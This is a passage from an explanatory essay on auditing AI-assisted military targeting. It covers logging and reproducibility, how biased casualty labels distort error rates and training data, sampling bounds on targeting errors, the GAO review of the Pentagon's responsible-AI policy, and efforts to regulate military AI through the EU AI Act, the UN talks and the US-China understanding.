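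An auditor who wants to find out why the program gave a score of 0.61 has to run the same version again on the same inputs, so the army must keep both. Repeating a run is harder with a language model, because it may answer the same question differently the next time and its supplier may have withdrawn the version. The Pentagon says it has stopped using Claude, so investigators might need help from Anthropic, which is fighting the Pentagon in court, to repeat a question that an officer put to Claude in March.

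The Pentagon accepted part of this in 2020, when it adopted five ethical principles for AI. IBM's *防衛のためのAI*, a Japanese-language sales page, quotes the principle of traceability, under which relevant staff should understand an AI system through auditable methods, data sources and documentation. IBM recommends giving each model a fact sheet that shows who is responsible for it, how its performance compares with people's, and who audited it, when and with what result. IBM sells related services, but the list is sensible. The principle mainly concerns how people build and document a system, and doesn't specify a log of each decision.

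### What was really there?

After a strike, auditors can compare the label with what was actually at the site. This is fairly easy if a drone films the wreck of a launcher or the army later captures the place. More often, the enemy holds the ground, the explosion has destroyed much of the evidence, and the aircraft has left for its next target. Witnesses may be afraid to talk or have reasons to lie.

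The records can also be biased. In the Afghan campaign described in the Drone Papers, the US military labelled unidentified dead people as enemies unless evidence emerged to clear them. Suppose that strikes kill 120 fighters and 80 civilians, and that evidence clears 20 of the civilians. The records would list 180 of the 200 dead as enemies, and an auditor who relied on them would conclude that 90 per cent were fighters, when the true share was 60 per cent.

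Developers may train the next version on those records. The training data would then include sixty civilians labelled as fighters, and the program would learn to look for people like them. Its measured accuracy could even improve, because the developers would be testing it against the same wrong labels.

Counting everyone as a civilian until proved otherwise is the legally safer rule before an attack, but it would also distort the statistics, so auditors need a third category for people whose status is unknown. If they can establish that 70 of the 200 were fighters and 20 were civilians, the share of fighters is between 35 and 90 per cent. More investigation would narrow that range.

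Police forces have a similar problem. Homeland Security Today's *GAO Develops Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Federal Agencies* describes a study in which researchers ran a crime-prediction program on a police database. The program picked out poor and minority districts regardless of their true crime rates, because it was trained on records that didn't represent all crime. The researchers found that it was behaving as intended. An army that knows most about the districts it already watches will tend to find its next suspects there too. It also learns nothing about the vehicles its software never flagged, because they aren't bombed and then inspected.

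Armies tend to investigate the strikes that journalists notice. A missile that killed one lorry driver might never be investigated, and the Pentagon has withheld its report even on Minab, where more than 150 people died. Auditors could reduce this bias by choosing strikes at random and investigating each one thoroughly, using hospital records, satellite pictures and names collected by groups such as Airwars.

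### No errors in 300 checks

Suppose that auditors investigate 300 randomly chosen targets and find that every one was correct. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the error rate *p* is about 1 per cent, the chance of a clean sample is 5 per cent. After a clean sample, the auditors can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of checks gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

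The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, and 1 per cent of 13,000 is 130. To bring the upper limit on the error rate down from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, or 13 targets, auditors would need about 3,000 checks without an error. If they found one error in 300 checks, the limit would rise to about 1.6 per cent, and with three errors it would be about 2.6 per cent.

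The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they would miss half, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with a true error rate of 2 per cent. A clean overall result is also compatible with a much higher error rate in one dangerous group of targets. If only ten of the 300 were old military buildings near homes, a clean result for those ten would still allow an error rate of up to 26 per cent among such buildings. After Minab, auditors would have good reason to check many more of them than a simple random sample would include.

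If each strike took one analyst two weeks to investigate, 300 investigations would occupy 12 people for about a year, which is a lot of staff time for a human rights group but very little for the Pentagon.

### Ten projects out of 378

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) came closest to an outside examination with its review of the Pentagon's "responsible AI" policy, published on 14 October 2026. A Senate report had called for the review. GAO traced the policy from the 2020 ethical principles to a 2021 memo with six tenets and a 2022 plan with 64 actions for carrying out those tenets.

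According to Military Times, 29 of the 64 actions were still incomplete in April 2026. The division that is supposed to promote the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council where parts of the Pentagon discuss problems with the policy didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO they'd had difficulties during that time that the council might have helped with.

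The Pentagon's digital and AI office has the main responsibility for developing and deploying AI, and it also oversees whether people do so responsibly, which leaves little separation between builders and overseers. The office's chief reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the department moved the office under its head of research and engineering.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one selected project each, including automatic target recognition and software agents. A majority reported at least initial steps towards oversight and applying the tenets, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But four respondents said that no requirements for their project matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). KJZZ's *The Pentagon's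 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, uses the milder wording that the requirements "weren't aligned" with the tenets, which could mean that some of them were.

Three of the ten respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their project in the field. That may be more encouraging than finding none, since a team that looks properly for risks will usually find some.

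The survey is too small to show how common these gaps are. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, so GAO asked about fewer than 3 per cent of them, and nothing suggests that it chose them at random. Even in a random sample, four out of ten could mean anything from 12 to 74 per cent of all projects. Officials were also describing their own work, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that some projects were at an early stage. Teams at that stage may reasonably not know yet who will monitor the finished systems.

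The survey also did not measure whether any of the software works. Software could fail in snow even if its project's paperwork covers all six tenets, and a project could have excellent tests without a written requirement. But the four examples are enough to show that a Pentagon AI project can start without such requirements.

GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and more staff for the division. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. That was only eight days after publication, so the delay is weak evidence of inaction. GAO's earlier recommendation that the Pentagon set a timeline for identifying which of its staff work on AI was still open in September 2025, which is stronger evidence.

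A full audit would go much further than a survey. GAO has a framework of key practices for federal agencies to follow when they design, develop, deploy and continuously monitor AI systems. No public audit of this kind seems to exist for Maven.

### The Pentagon's own rules

Czyz told NPR that the six tenets are in "a memo, right, at the end of the day", not in a department instruction, so an official who ignores them may annoy a superior but breaks no binding rule.

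Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, binds the department. It requires developers to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that is open to interpretation.

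The directive comes closer to covering Maven than its reputation suggests. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows for functions that point out and rank possible targets, provided that an operator chooses which to attack. The testing rules therefore apply to ranking software that is part of a weapon system, but officials can argue that software on a separate platform serving hundreds of different weapons is not part of any of them. The argument is odd, because a fault in the shared platform could cause far more wrong strikes than a fault in one missile.

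The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive. That deadline passed in September, and it isn't clear whether the new version is finished. Tan wrote in July that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the Pentagon has to settle the definition before anyone can say which tests apply to which software.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, told the department to become an "AI first" fighting force, set new timelines for development, and ordered it to measure how much new AI improves its missions. GAO reports that the strategy also clarified that responsible AI now means using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over such restrictions. A model without them can still be badly tested, so the change doesn't help anyone find out its error rate.

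The strategy's measurements could help if they included errors. But if a commander's report counts only targets processed per hour, a program that flags more lorries will look like an improvement even if many of the flags are wrong.

### Brussels, Geneva and Shenzhen

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest law on AI, but Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments regard defence as a national matter, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework for military AI. If an army's supplier sells the same program to a police force, the exemption doesn't cover the police's use of it.

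By contrast, the Act will require a police system that identifies people in a crowd from their faces to log when someone used it, which database it searched, which image produced a match and who verified the result. In most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. European police may therefore have to keep better records of stopping someone at a railway station than the Act would require of an army for bombing a house. The army must still follow the law of war, including the duty to verify a target, but that law doesn't list the records it must keep.

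The United Nations talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, so they don't cover a program that recommends a target for an officer to approve. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

The treaty's latest review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. Governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate" in the mandate.

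ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The conference decides by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision that the rest support. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee.

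The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. A treaty on those terms would still not apply to Lavender as long as an officer approved each name.

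The understanding between the United States and China is broader and much vaguer. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

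The two sentences describe different agreements. Recommending one house in Gaza is a military decision, but bombing it is hardly a major operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding, so nobody can check its wording. The Chinese account is even more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* also gives the Chinese version and includes no promise about military operations.

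Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Sky News Arabia adds that Bessent did not define a major operation or say how the two sides' compliance could be verified. The strike on Minab would have complied with Bessent's wording because senior officers approved it, and so would every strike based on Lavender, even when a person spent 20 seconds checking each name.

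The understanding may still be useful because officials in both countries can quote it when someone proposes removing people from decisions to attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions must stay with people. A later agreement could contain such definitions. Checking compliance would be harder. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a military could remove the human approval step from its software after an inspector had seen an officer use it.

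### Should audits be compulsory?

Hegseth made the strongest argument for speed in a January speech, saying that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". During a war the enemy may change its camouflage overnight, and soldiers could die while a better model waits three months for review.

This is a good objection to slow approval of every update. It is much weaker against logs, which software fills in while people work, and it doesn't apply to auditing a sample of strikes afterwards. For urgent updates, the army could test the new model overnight on a fixed set of pictures, release it if its results hadn't got worse, and do the fuller tests later.

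Secrecy is a good reason not to publish detailed results, but auditors with security clearances could still read them. The army could publish only the number of strikes the auditors examined, the overall error rate with its uncertainty, and the number of cases the auditors couldn't resolve. An overall error rate gives the enemy a little information, but probably less than it gets by watching which of its decoys are bombed.

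States also fear that strict rules will give an advantage to adversaries who don't follow them. That fear is reasonable when a rule bans a weapon, but a duty to test mostly takes time and staff. Testing makes up for some of that by reducing the number of missiles wasted on the wrong targets, such as a timber lorry mistaken for a launcher. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

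He is largely right about testing, but less so about counting the dead. An army gains from knowing that its software confuses lorries with launchers. It may gain much less, at least in the short term, from establishing that 60 people in its records were civilians, and doing so may expose it to lawsuits and bad press. Armed forces are less likely to count the dead voluntarily than to do any other part of an audit, so a legal duty would add the most there.

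Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September that government agencies seemed to have put rapid adoption of AI ahead of effective governance. Reed wants Congress to set rules for military AI, but a law could easily produce more paperwork and little else. By April the Pentagon had completed 35 of the 64 actions in its own plan, but that count doesn't show whether any target was correct. A better law would require specific records and have people outside the command that fires the weapons measure the error rate.

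An audit requirement would also need an exception for emergencies, and commanders would be tempted to use it often. Before the strike on Minab, they bypassed a warning for the sake of "expediency". They could skip an audit for the same reason, unless each exception had to include an officer's name and be sent to someone outside the command with the power to ask why.
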